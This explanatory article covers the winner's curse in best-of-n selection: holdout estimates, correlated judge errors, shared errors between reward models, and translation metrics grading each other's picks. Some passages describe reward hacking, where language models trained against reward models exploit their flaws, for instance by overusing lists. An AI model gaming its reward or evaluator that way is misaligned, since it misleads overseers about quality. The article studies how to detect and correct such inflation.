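A biased estimate can be closer to the truth than an unbiased one that varies a lot. Shah and Li compare estimates by mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias. For normal noise with variance σ², and with all but one column of scores used to choose the answer, the worst-case error of the best unbiased estimate is proportional to σ²/√K, where K is the number of scores. Allowing some bias improves this to σ²/K. Quadrupling the number of scores therefore halves the error of the unbiased estimate but cuts the error of the biased one to a quarter.

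For two equally good answers, the error of Holdout is exactly

σ²/K + σ²(K − 1) / (πK√(2K − 3))

Reporting the higher of the two row averages has an error of σ²/K, which is 0.063σ² at K = 16 and 0.016σ² at K = 64. The unbiased estimate has larger errors of 0.118σ² and 0.044σ². Its error shrinks more slowly because only a few columns are left for grading. If the number of columns used for choosing stays fixed as K grows, its error also shrinks in proportion to 1/K.

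Simulations with 16 scores per answer and σ = 1 show that either method can have the lower error:

| Answers in pool | n | Average scores of the answers | Error of Holdout | Error of highest row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | All equal | 0.045 | 0.080 |
| 8 | 4 | Two equally good, the rest worse | 0.025 | 0.022 |
| 8 | 8 | All equal | 0.182 | 0.150 |
| 8 | 8 | Two equally good, the rest worse | 0.118 | 0.063 |
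| 8 | 8 | One best, the rest spaced below it | 0.067 | 0.062 |

The biased estimate had the smaller error in seven of the nine settings with 16 scores, but these are errors for a single prompt. Most reports average over many prompts, and for those the biased estimate can be much less accurate. With n = 8 equally good answers, the row average of the winner is too high by about 0.36, and the square of that bias makes up 0.127 of the 0.150 squared error. Averaging over 1,000 similar prompts would leave the 0.127 unchanged, while the squared error of Holdout would fall to about 0.0002.

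*Valuing Winners* also finds that the results depend on how close the options are. In simulated experiments with two similar treatments, cross-fitting, which also separates choosing from grading, was the best way to reduce bias in the winner's estimate. When the treatments differed by 0.8 standard deviations, the uncorrected estimate did best.

### When the repeated scores are correlated

Holdout requires independent scores, and Shah and Li tested what happens when they are not independent. They simulated 40,000 pools in which each answer had eight scores that shared part of their error. The answers' average scores lay between 0 and 1, and the errors had a standard deviation of 0.4. The total bias is the difference between the estimate and the value of a policy whose scores are independent.

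| Correlation between repeated scores | Excess over the chosen answers' true averages | Loss from worse choices | Total bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.1 | 0.055 | −0.016 | 0.039 |
| 0.4 | 0.183 | −0.048 | 0.135 |
| 0.8 | 0.307 | −0.072 | 0.236 |

The total understates how much the chosen answers are overrated, because recurring errors also lead to worse choices, which lowers the estimate. At a correlation of 0.8, the estimate exceeds the true averages of the chosen answers by 0.307.

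Even a correlation of 0.1 between the errors in repeated scores leaves considerable inflation in the held-out score, because averaging several scores reduces the noise but not the recurring error. If the correlation is ρ and the answer is selected by its average over J scores, the held-out score repeats a fraction Jρ / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) of the error in that average. With seven scores in the average, that fraction is 44% at a correlation of 0.1, 82% at 0.4 and 97% at 0.8.

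The recurring part acts like stable error, but Shah and Li's definitions treat the two differently. Their target is the judge's own average score for the chosen answer. If a judge always gives long answers five extra points, those points are part of the target, and Holdout counts as unbiased even though people would rate the answers lower. All of their experiments use synthetic scores, so the results don't show how close to independent a real judge's repeated scores are. Shah and Li suggest randomizing the order of the calls and using separate sessions to expose errors that scores share because of when or how the judge produced them.

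### Statistical corrections for a noisy winner

Statisticians have also developed corrections that need no fresh scores. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, start with one noisy estimate for each option and construct a confidence interval for the winner. A cautious method widens the intervals for all the options until they hold at the same time. With 16 options and normal errors, this widens a 95% interval from about ±2 standard errors to about ±3. Their "zoom correction" adjusts mainly for the options that had a realistic chance of winning, so the interval is nearly the ordinary width when the winner is clear and wider when the race is close. It extends further below the winner's estimate than above it, because that estimate is more likely to be too high.

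On Chatbot Arena data, a conventional correction left nine models that might truly have the highest win rate, and the zoom correction narrowed the list to six. Both corrections account for the limited number of votes. If voters tend to reward a confident tone, a model with that tone keeps its advantage however many votes come in.

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates the overstatement by resampling. The method repeatedly draws a smaller set of tasks from a benchmark, finds the winner on that set and measures how far its score there exceeds its score on the full benchmark. It then scales this excess down to estimate the excess at the benchmark's full size. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, the correction lowered the score of the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. In tests on held-out tasks from 14 benchmarks, it reduced the average error in the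 top score from 2.38 to 0.73 percentage points.

None of these corrections can detect error that recurs every time the judge scores the same answer. Zrnic and Fithian define their target as the average of the noisy estimate, which includes any such error. A deterministic reward model gives an answer the same score every time, so their interval would shrink to the reported score, and resampling the repeated scores would give an estimated inflation of zero.

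*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* shows how large the remaining error can be. It simulates assigning refugees to cities where no assignment can beat a random one. The estimated employment gains were still around 60% under a standard evaluation, which uses the same predictive model to choose the assignments and estimate their results. The estimated gains were also substantial with resampling added.

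Collecting more judgments from the same judge does not help either. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves this for judges that compare answers in pairs and have a fixed preference for some feature, such as elaborate wording. Suppose the judge prefers an elaborate answer to a plain one by one point on the Bradley–Terry scale. The elaborate answer may be one point better, the two may be equally good with the judge giving a one-point bonus for elaboration, or the elaborate answer may be one point worse with a two-point bonus. All three explanations predict the same verdicts in every comparison. In data from real judges, every assumed size of the bonus fitted equally well, and using 26 times as many comparisons did not change this.

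Changing the answers can reveal the judge's bonus for elaborate writing, which repeated scoring cannot. If the judge sees the same content in a plain and an elaborate version, the quality is the same, so any difference in its verdicts comes from the bonus. GPT-4o-mini preferred the elaborate version in every such pair. Including these pairs in the comparisons made it possible to estimate the size of the bonus from the judge's verdicts alone. The method works only for features that someone already suspects and can alter without changing the answer's quality. Length and formatting often meet these conditions, but a subtle mistake in a proof that the judge misses does not.

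## Does a separately trained reward model give a fair score?

Developers train a held-out reward model separately from the selector and use it only for evaluation. Its average score for the chosen answers is fair if its errors are unrelated to the selector's. In practice, reward models share errors, so the held-out model also overrates some of the answers that the selector overrates. Its score is therefore still inflated, though usually less than the selector's own score.

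### Inflation from shared error

Let e now stand for the selector's total error, stable error and scoring noise together, so that its score is s = q + e. The held-out model gives the same answer the score

t = q + f

where f is its own error. As in the normal model above, quality and errors follow normal distributions, and both errors average zero and are unrelated to quality. They may be related to each other.

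The covariance Cov(e, f) is the average product of the two errors. It is positive if the two models tend to overrate the same answers and zero if their errors are unrelated. Among answers with selector score s, the held-out model's average error is

E[f | s] = (s − m) · Cov(e, f) / Var(s)

where m is the average quality of answers to the prompt. The winner's score is on average sd(s) · k(n) above m, so the held-out model overrates the winner by

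inflation = Cov(e, f) / sd(s) · k(n)

If the evaluator is also the selector, f equals e and the formula gives the same-scorer inflation derived earlier. If a noisy judge scores its own choice again, the covariance is the variance of its stable error. The formula also covers other pairs of scorers, such as when one translation metric grades translations picked by another.

Suppose n = 16, and quality and both errors each have a variance of 1. Then sd(s) is √2, k(n) is 1.77, and the selector's own score shows a gain of 2.50 over an unselected answer.

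| Correlation between the two errors | Gain in the evaluator's score | True gain | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1.56 | 1.25 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 1.87 | 1.25 | 0.62 |
| 0.75 | 2.19 | 1.25 | 0.94 |
| 1 (the selector itself) | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

If the correlation is 0.5, the held-out model removes half of the inflation, but a third of the gain it measures is still false. In the normal model, that fraction is the same for every n.

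An evaluator with independent errors doesn't have to be accurate. If its error f is unrelated to everything that influenced the choice, f averages zero for the winner, as it does for any other answer, whatever the distribution of f. An evaluator with an error variance of 4 would still show a gain of 1.25 on average, though measuring that gain precisely would take more prompts.

Adding more prompts or more evaluators of the same kind makes the measured gain more stable but does not reduce the bias from shared error. If five held-out models each have an error correlation of 0.5 with the selector, the average of their scores still shows a gain of 1.87, because the covariance of an average is the average of the covariances.

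An evaluator's accuracy limits the inflation, because Cov(e, f) can't exceed sd(e) · sd(f). In the example above, an evaluator whose errors had a standard deviation of 0.2 could overrate the winner by at most 0.25. Benchmarks help find accurate models. When Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose answers to tests of mathematics, coding and other skills, the average results correlated at 0.87 with the models' benchmark scores. But a benchmark score measures only how often a model errs, and two models with the same score may share most of their errors or hardly any.

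### Why agreement between the scorers is not enough

An obvious check is to have both models score some ordinary, unselected answers and see how well they agree. Unfortunately, two scorers can agree because both track quality or because both make the same mistakes:

correlation of s and t = (Var(q) + Cov(e, f)) / (sd(s) · sd(t))

In the example with an error correlation of 0.5, the two scores have a correlation of (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. If the errors are instead independent and quality has a variance of 3, the correlation is also 3/4 = 0.75. The raw scores vary more in the second case, but that doesn't help distinguish the two cases because the scale of a reward model is arbitrary. The table therefore measures all gains in standard deviations of the scores, again for n = 16.

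| | Error correlation 0.5, quality variance 1 | Independent errors, quality variance 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between scorers on random answers | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Gain in the selector's score | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Gain in the evaluator's score | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| True gain | 0.88 | 1.32 |

A team could observe only the first three rows from the scores, and those rows are identical in both cases. The evaluator's estimate of the gain is correct if the errors are independent, but half again too high if they are correlated.

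The drop from 1.77 to 1.32 shows only the part of the selector's error that the evaluator doesn't share, so it isn't necessarily the full correction for selection. A large drop is a good reason to distrust the selector's score, but it isn't evidence that the evaluator's lower score is right.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves a general version of this for any number of scorers. If a quantity h averages zero over the answers to a prompt, such as a bonus for above-average length, then adding h to the true quality of each answer and subtracting it from every scorer's error leaves all the scores unchanged. No statistic computed from the scores can therefore distinguish "longer answers are better" from "every scorer overrates longer answers." Disagreement among scorers doesn't reveal this kind of error either, because they all share it. Shah and Li similarly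 conclude that, for repeated scores from one judge, an observed correlation cannot certify how large the bias is.

Separating the two cases requires some outside measure of quality, such as a unit test or a careful human rating. It need not be perfect, but its noise causes a problem of its own. Let the measure be u = q + η, where the noise η is unrelated to both models' errors. Subtracting u from both scores to estimate their errors gives

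Cov(s − u, t − u) = Cov(e, f) + Var(η)

The noise in the measure therefore looks like error that the two reward models share. If their errors are independent, each with a variance of 1, and the noise has a variance of 0.5, the errors will appear to have a correlation of 0.33. Afrin and Shihab solve this by using two measures with unrelated noise, subtracting one from the selector's score and the other from the evaluator's, so that the noise no longer looks like shared error.

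This worked in their simulations, but suitable pairs of measures are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab tried two held-out reward models from different families and found a rank correlation between them of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. A team that only wants to know how far the evaluator overrates the winners has an easier task, because it can average t − u over the chosen answers, where unbiased noise in u cancels out.

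### How reward models come to share errors

Two reward models can acquire the same errors in several ways:

- **The same comparisons.** If the preferred answers in a data set happen to be longer, or if some labels are wrong, both models learn from the same accidents.
- **The same annotators.** New comparisons by the same people, following the same instructions, reflect the same tastes. Gao and colleagues mention labellers who choose answers that only appear to match what they intended.
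- **The same base model.** Developers usually make a reward model by further training an existing language model, and the result keeps some of that model's preferences.
- **The same labelling model.** If one language model marks the better answer in both sets of comparisons, both reward models learn its preferences, including the mistaken ones.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence about base models from ten leading reward models built on either Gemma or Llama, two families of openly available language models. One test looked for the highest-scoring one-word answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model based on Gemma gave its top scores to variations of "Love", and one based on Llama gave its top scores to variations of "Freedom", even though the same developer had trained both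 on the same preference data.

Across 54 prompts of this kind, the reward models based on Llama favoured words about achievement and ability, while those based on Gemma favoured words about relationships. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the underlying language models, and it appeared again when they trained their own reward models on both bases with identical data and settings. An evaluator built on the selector's base model is therefore likely to share such preferences even if it is trained on new comparisons. Single-word answers reveal a preference clearly, but they don't show how much it would inflate the score of a full answer chosen by best-of-n.

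The texts in the comparisons are another possible source of shared error. *One Bias After Another* (2026) points out that answers by Llama, Qwen and Gemma models make up much of several popular preference data sets. Reward models trained on these data may reward a familiar style as well as quality. Two developers who never exchanged data could therefore build reward models with the same bias if both used public comparisons.

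Even very closely related reward models differ in some of their errors. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data. All ten used the same frozen language model, and only the small final part that produces the score was trained separately. The variance of the ten scores for the same answer still averaged more than 4. Some of this variance may come from the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores. The rest is error specific to one training run, which a second run can remove from the evaluation.

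### WebGPT's validation reward model

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) used a separately trained reward model to grade best-of-n answers and compared its predictions with human preferences. The system was a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that searched the web before answering. It wrote 4, 16 or 64 answers to each question, and a reward model chose one. Because human evaluation was noisy and expensive, the researchers relied for many experiments on a 175-billion-parameter "validation" reward model, which they had trained on a separate part of the data.

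The validation model graded the chosen answers on the usual log-odds scale. To save computation, the researchers averaged over all subsets of size n from one large pool of answers, as Holdout Best-of-N does.

The validation model predicted human preference well for n up to 64, so a held-out reward model can work in practice, at least at moderate n. At n = 64, people preferred the chosen answer to an unselected one 68% of the time, which corresponds to a gain of about 0.75 points. Nakano and colleagues wrote that at sufficiently large n, the validation model would overestimate human preference too. They also found that it predicted well only when the language model itself had not been trained against a reward model.

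The test used human preference as the truth, so it couldn't detect the human judges' own mistakes. WebGPT's answers came with quotations from web pages, and judges rated how well these supported the answer. Nakano and colleagues warn that this encourages a model to pick convincing references, even if they don't fairly represent the evidence. Both reward models learned from such ratings, so they could overrate an answer with one-sided references, as could the judges in the test.

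A few months later, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) described a similar test for reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself to increase its reward. The researchers split their comparisons in half and trained a set of reward models on each half. As the language model trained, the reward models used to train it scored it increasingly higher than the held-out ones did. The researchers still called the experiments inconclusive, because the two sets of reward models might fail in the same way.

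### What a "gold" reward model measures

Measuring the gap between reward and quality at very large n would take a huge number of human ratings, so in 2022 Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of them. A proxy then chose the best of n answers, and the gold model graded the choice.

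The gold score fell further behind the proxy's as n grew and could eventually decline. Proxies did better when they were larger or had more training data, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than guessing. Using a larger language model to write the answers barely changed the gap between proxy and gold scores.

In this experiment the gold score is the true quality by definition. The gap therefore measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model and doesn't account for the gold model's own departure from human judgement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that the results may not carry over to real settings, partly because reward models are substantially correlated.

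The shared-error formula shows how a gold score could overstate the gain if it is read as a measure of human preference. Let the gold score be q + f, where q is quality as careful humans would judge it. A proxy trained on gold labels inherits f and adds its own error g, so its score is q + f + g. If all three parts are independent with a variance of 1, selecting the best of 16 outputs by proxy score raises the proxy score by 3.06, the gold score by 2.04 and true quality by 1.02. Half of the gain in the gold score would be false, because the proxy favors outputs that the gold model overrates.

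The same limit applies to later work with this design. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with open models, a 7-billion-parameter gold model and up to 12,500 answers per prompt. They also ran a version with a quarter of the training labels wrong, to imitate disagreement among human annotators. Choosing answers by the lowest of five proxy scores, or by the average score minus a penalty for disagreement among the scores, prevented any decline in the gold score.

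That is good evidence that combining proxies helps against errors that differ from one training run to the next, but it does not show whether combining them helps against errors that all five learned from the gold model. *Helping or Herding?*, which used comparisons made by people, reached the less optimistic conclusion that combining reward models reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still uses a fixed reward model, with 70 billion parameters, as its measure of truth, and varies the number of training comparisons from 600 to 300,000.

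### Choosing n with a held-out model

Shared error can also lead a team to sample too many answers. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) developed HedgeTune, a method that finds the n at which true reward peaks. It needs a one-time sample of answers with both proxy and true scores, and they suggest that a language-model judge could supply the true scores. If the judge or held-out reward model shares the selector's errors, its scores will keep rising after true quality starts to fall.

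The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted, d(α − βd), roughly estimates the size of this mistake. It peaks at d = α/(2β). If shared error makes α look 50% larger, the same inflation as in the example with an error correlation of 0.5, the evaluator's score peaks at a d that is 1.5 times too high. If the best n is 100, the team would choose about 9,000. It would then generate 90 times as many answers and lose a quarter of the gain available at n = 100.

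*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) points out that the normal model never predicts a decline, so it would not reveal this danger on its own. The paper's simulations show that the normal model can also be too optimistic. It predicts that a scorer with a correlation of about 0.5 with true quality will capture half of the gain that a perfect scorer would bring. With 4,096 answers, the scorer captured only about 32%, because it had weaknesses that selection could exploit. An evaluator with the same weaknesses would not detect the shortfall.

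### Reward models from the same pretraining run

*Helping or Herding?*, a paper from Google, measures how much the scores of chosen answers depend on shared pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns from a large body of text. The researchers pretrained five copies of the T5 model at each of three sizes. The copies at each size differed only in their random seed, which determined their starting values and the sample of text they saw. The researchers then trained five reward models from each copy, using the same preference data but different seeds, giving 25 reward models at each size.

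One reward model chose the best of n answers. The researchers compared its own score for the winner with the scores from models that shared its pretraining run and from models that did not. These are the average scores for the largest models, with 3 billion parameters, on a task of summarizing Reddit posts:

| n | Selector's own score | Models from the same pretraining run | Models from other pretraining runs |
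|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.51 |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

At n = 64, the selector scored its choices 0.53 points higher than models from other pretraining runs did. Other models from the selector's own run scored them 0.28 points higher than models from other runs did, so just over half of the excess is error that comes with the pretraining run. At the largest n, this share was between 53% and 73% for summaries and between 41% and 64% for dialogue, depending on model size, and was lowest for the largest models on both tasks.

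The excess over models from other runs grew from 0.27 points at n = 4 to 0.43 at n = 16 and 0.53 at n = 64. Scaled to match the n = 4 figure, the normal model predicts 0.46 and 0.61. Its prediction of slow growth is roughly right, but it slightly overestimates the rate.

An ordinary accuracy test would not have shown how much the reward models differ. The 25 large models agreed with human choices between summaries 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points. Yet pairs from different pretraining runs picked the same summary out of 16 only 40% of the time, compared with 57% for pairs from the same run.

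These results are evidence about shared error, but they do not measure the true quality of the chosen answers. Models from different runs still shared an architecture, a source of pretraining text and a set of human comparisons, so the score of 2.35 may also be too high. Training language models against the reward models with reinforcement learning produced signs of this, since different pretraining had not prevented the reward models from overrating lists. In the dialogue preference data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained a list. After training, the figure was roughly 50% for language models trained against three of the five reward models, and also for those trained against the average of all five.

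The researchers also graded the trained language models with a larger T5 reward model, trained on the same preference data, and with PaLM 2, a Google language model that was not trained on those data. The PaLM 2 grades showed more cases in which further training made the answers worse. The researchers concluded that an evaluator can overestimate performance if it was trained on the same preference data as the selector. The effect is probably smaller in best-of-n, because reinforcement learning shifts a model's outputs much further than best-of-64 does.

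### Making the evaluator more independent

Splitting the training data is the easiest way to get a held-out reward model, and it removes some shared error. A mislabelled comparison in one half can't affect the model trained on the other half, and a chance pattern in one half is unlikely to recur in the other. But the two models still share annotators, instructions, a base model and a source of answers. *Helping or Herding?* criticizes the 2022 experiment with two halves because the base models were pretrained on the same text, so the held-out scores may have understated how much the language model was exploiting the reward model.

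An invented example shows how much could remain. Suppose the selector's error has a variance of 1, of which 0.3 comes from the annotators' tastes, 0.3 from the base model, 0.2 from the particular comparisons and 0.2 from the training run. Quality again has a variance of 1 and n = 16, so the true gain is 1.25.

| Evaluator | Shared error variance | Gain in its score |
|---|---|---|
| The selector itself | 1.0 | 2.50 |
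| Same data and base model, new training run | 0.8 | 2.25 |
| Other half of the comparisons, same base model | 0.6 | 2.00 |
| Other half of the comparisons, different base model | 0.3 | 1.62 |
| Comparisons by different annotators, different base model | 0 | 1.25 |

With these numbers, the data split removes only 40% of the inflation. The real proportions are unknown and will differ from one pair of models to another. The split also usually makes the selector choose less well, because it trains on only half the comparisons. Collecting new comparisons for the evaluator avoids this problem, and different annotators can label them.

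Different annotators are most useful if their instructions differ too. For one human evaluation, Nakano and colleagues hired new contractors and gave them much shorter instructions, because they worried that the detailed criteria used for training might not match what ordinary users want. An evaluator trained on such ratings would be less likely to repeat errors caused by the original criteria.

A different base model should remove the preferences that Christian and colleagues traced to pretraining, but the two reward models may still share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from different developers often make the same mistakes, especially if both are accurate, and in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) the two judges with the most similar errors came from different families. Changing only the training seed seems to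 help even less. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), two judges that differed only in their seed had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

Using two evaluators helps only if they differ from each other as well as from the selector. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) graded best-of-8 choices with two public reward models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Both were built on Llama 3.1, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated evaluators. Averaging over 1,000 prompts and 50 repetitions makes chance an unlikely explanation for the study's results, but it doesn't remove any preferences the two evaluators share.

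The evaluator's training data should also include the kind of answers it will grade. The answers that win at large n are unusual, and even reward models trained quite differently can make the same mistake about unfamiliar text. *Helping or Herding?* suggests that this is why all its reward models overrated the same features. WebGPT's reward model was trained mainly on ordinary answers and answers chosen by best-of-n, and Nakano and colleagues think this may have made it more robust to selection. Comparisons between high-scoring answers are therefore especially valuable for training an evaluator.

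An evaluator can share the selecting model's errors even if it has new annotators, a different base model and suitable training answers, because some errors come from human judgement in general. If most people are impressed by an answer with many references, any reward model trained on human preferences is likely to reward the references, whether or not they support the answer. To detect that error, someone has to check the references.

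## What happened when translations picked by one metric were graded by another?

When a translation system uses an automatic metric to choose among its own drafts, the chosen drafts also score better on closely related metrics, even though human raters often see no improvement. Grading with a different metric therefore reduces the inflation but does not reliably remove it.

Machine translation provides the best-documented tests of grading outputs with a different metric from the one that selected them. Many translation systems already use metrics to select their output, researchers have a dozen or more other metrics for grading the result, and human raters can mark individual errors. Older metrics such as chrF and BLEU count the character or word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference translation. Neural metrics such as COMET, BLEURT and MetricX are models trained to predict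 a quality rating, much as reward models are. These neural metrics also share errors because most of them have similar architectures and learned from similar data, as Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*.

### Two ways to choose a translation

A quality-estimation (QE) metric scores a translation by comparing it with the source text, without a reference translation. QE reranking is best-of-n with a QE metric as the selector. The system samples n translations and keeps the one with the highest score.

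Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding uses a metric that needs a reference translation. A new text has none, so the other candidates serve as references. The system scores each candidate against all the others and keeps the one with the highest average. For 128 candidates this takes about 16,000 comparisons, while QE reranking needs only 128 scores.

MBR decoding can pick a translation with a mistake because the mistake is common among the candidates. Suppose three of five candidates contain the same mistake. Two candidates that agree on the disputed word have a similarity of 0.9, and two that disagree have a similarity of 0.6. A mistaken candidate's average similarity to the other four is (2 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.6) / 4 = 0.75, and a correct one's is (0.9 + 3 × 0.6) / 4 = 0.675, so MBR decoding picks a mistaken one.

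MBR decoding also differs from best-of-n in what researchers report afterwards. In QE reranking, they report the same score that was used to pick the winner, so the winner is guaranteed to look best on that metric. After MBR decoding, they usually score the winner against a human reference. This resembles getting a fresh score from a noisy judge, in that it removes errors caused by the particular set of candidates but keeps the metric's stable biases. The formulas for independently scored answers apply only roughly to MBR decoding, because each candidate's score depends on the rest of the pool.

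### Metrics grading each other's picks

In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) had Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro write 128 translations of each passage, in 14 language pairs. They used one metric at a time to pick a translation of each passage, then graded the picks with all the other metrics. The baseline was greedy decoding, in which the model writes a single translation by always choosing the most probable next piece of text.

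The table gives average scores from three of the evaluators. For MetricX, lower is better.

| Selector | MetricX | XCOMET-XXL | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy decoding) | 1.58 | 82.3 | 57.2 |
| MetricX | 0.656 | 85.5 | 50.3 |
| MetricX-QE | 0.899 | 84.4 | 49.3 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 50.4 |
| CometKiwi23-XXL | 1.43 | 86.6 | 51.7 |
| COMET22 | 1.40 | 84.7 | 55.3 |
| BLEURT | 1.35 | 83.8 | 53.2 |
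| chrF | 1.54 | 82.6 | 58.6 |

Each metric gave its best score to the translations it had picked, and usually its second best to those picked by a closely related metric. MetricX scored the picks of MetricX-QE, its reference-free version, far better than those of any unrelated metric. XCOMET-XXL gave its second-highest score to the picks of CometKiwi23-XXL, another COMET metric.

When MetricX-QE picked the translations, whether they appeared to improve depended on which metric graded them. Their MetricX-QE error score fell 70%, from 1.16 to 0.349. Their MetricX error score fell 43% and their XCOMET-XXL score rose 2.1 points, so a team relying on either of these two metrics would have reported a clear improvement. But their COMET22 score fell from 85.2 to 84.4, BLEURT from 77.3 to 75.6, and chrF by almost 8 points.

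The fall in chrF doesn't prove that the translations were worse. A good translation can use different words from the reference, and candidates chosen by a neural metric may do so more often. An evaluator can be biased against the selector's picks as well as in their favour. When it is biased against them, the covariance in the shared-error formula is negative, and the evaluator's score understates the gain. A disagreement between XCOMET-XXL and chrF therefore doesn't show which of the two is wrong.

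### What human raters found

Kovacs and colleagues had people assess the translations in six language pairs: English into German, Hindi, Malayalam, Hausa and Swahili, and Chinese into English. For 400 passages in each pair, raters marked errors and their severity, which gave every translation a penalty from 0 to 25. The same person rated all the competing translations of a passage, so differences in strictness between raters could not favour one method.

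Human raters generally found no improvement over greedy decoding when a single metric selected the translations. They rated the selected translations significantly worse in four cases: MetricX for Chinese to English, MetricX-QE and IndicCOMET for English to Malayalam, and AfriCOMET-QE for English to Swahili. Those same translations scored significantly better than the greedy ones on other neural metrics. MetricX-QE's picks, for example, had higher average scores than the greedy output on six other neural metrics.

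COMET22 and BLEURT showed the correct direction of change for MetricX-QE, so scoring with a different metric can reveal a problem. But a team with only the automatic scores would have had no reason to trust those two metrics over the other six, and a majority vote among the eight would have given the wrong direction.

These results compare selection with greedy decoding, which is a stricter baseline than a randomly sampled translation. Sampling produces varied translations, some of them bad, so a metric might choose much better than chance and still only match greedy decoding. The study shows that the reported gains over greedy decoding were largely false, but the metrics may still have had some skill in choosing among the samples, since the raters did not assess random ones.

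Much of the trouble came from translations that were fluent but inaccurate. In Chinese-to-English user reviews, for example, choosing translations with MetricX lowered the average penalty for fluency errors from 0.51 to 0.22 but raised the penalty for accuracy errors from 1.23 to 2.36. The total penalty rose from 2.28 to 2.93.

When one metric picks a mistranslation, a metric from a different family can also miss the error. In one Chinese example, a customer phones to ask whether an order has shipped, and the seller answers that it hasn't yet but can go out in the afternoon. MBR decoding picked the same English translation whether it used MetricX or XCOMET-XXL, and that translation says the seller doesn't have the item in stock yet. The human rater gave it 10 penalty points for accuracy and gave the greedy translation none. MetricX scored the mistranslation 0.259, much better than the greedy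 translation's 0.659 (lower is better), and XCOMET-XXL gave it a perfect 1.000.

CometKiwi23-XXL and COMET22 scored the mistaken version below the greedy one, and MetricX-QE picked a correct translation. MetricX may have missed the error because in MBR decoding it compares candidates only with one another, not with the source. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that fluent but made-up text can be selected this way if it appears in many candidates.

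The most successful method combined several metrics. It ranked the 128 candidates separately by each metric and chose the one with the best average rank. Human raters significantly preferred its picks to greedy output, and it had the best result in five of the six language pairs. The combination included both neural metrics and text-overlap metrics such as chrF, so an error peculiar to one metric had less influence.

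### Why earlier studies found a benefit

Several earlier studies had reached a more favourable conclusion. Kovacs and colleagues cite work by Freitag and colleagues (2022, 2023) and Tomani and colleagues (2023) in which human raters preferred translations chosen by MBR decoding or QE reranking to greedy ones. Unbabel, a translation company, reports that MBR decoding, alone or after a first round of reranking, reduced severe errors by up to 40% in its 2022 study.

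One explanation is that translation models have improved. In the earlier studies, raters scored professional reference translations above greedy output, but Gemini's greedy translations beat the references in all six language pairs. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that selection used to help mainly by removing clumsy wording. Models that already write fluently benefit much less from this, and the harm from the metric's errors can outweigh the remaining benefit.

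This fits the normal model, in which error makes up a larger share of the reported gain when the candidates differ less in quality. But that doesn't fully explain the result, because the same pools of 128 contained better translations that the combined metrics selected and the individual metrics missed.

The newer result is also limited because all the candidates came from one model, now several generations old, and only one person rated each translation. Kovacs and colleagues checked whether unfamiliar kinds of text, such as social media posts and transcribed speech, explained the poor results, and found no clear pattern. They also considered whether they had chosen the wrong metrics. Among the metrics that the raters had not tested as selectors, only XCOMET-XL agreed better with the human ratings, so another choice would probably not have changed the results much.

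### How the distortion passes from COMET to BLEURT

Pombal and colleagues examined individual translations to see how selection changes the relationship between metrics. Tower-v2, a translation model developed by Unbabel, wrote 20 candidates for each passage, and one metric at a time chose among them by MBR decoding. These are the average scores for English to Chinese:

| Selector | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | chrF |
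|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy decoding) | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 43.23 |
| COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 39.75 |
| BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 38.91 |
| chrF | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 | 43.45 |

A rise of more than one COMET point is large, and by a published conversion it would normally mean that people prefer the higher-scoring system more than 90% of the time. Pombal and colleagues warn that the conversion does not hold when COMET was used to choose the translations.

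The comparison was an improvement that didn't involve metrics, replacing the 7-billion-parameter version of Tower-v2 with the 70-billion one. In more than 70% of cases, COMET and chrF agreed on whether that change made a translation better or worse. When the improvement came from selecting translations with COMET, the two metrics agreed in about 63% of cases, and in roughly a third COMET rose while chrF fell. Translations whose chrF score didn't change still gained almost two COMET points on average.

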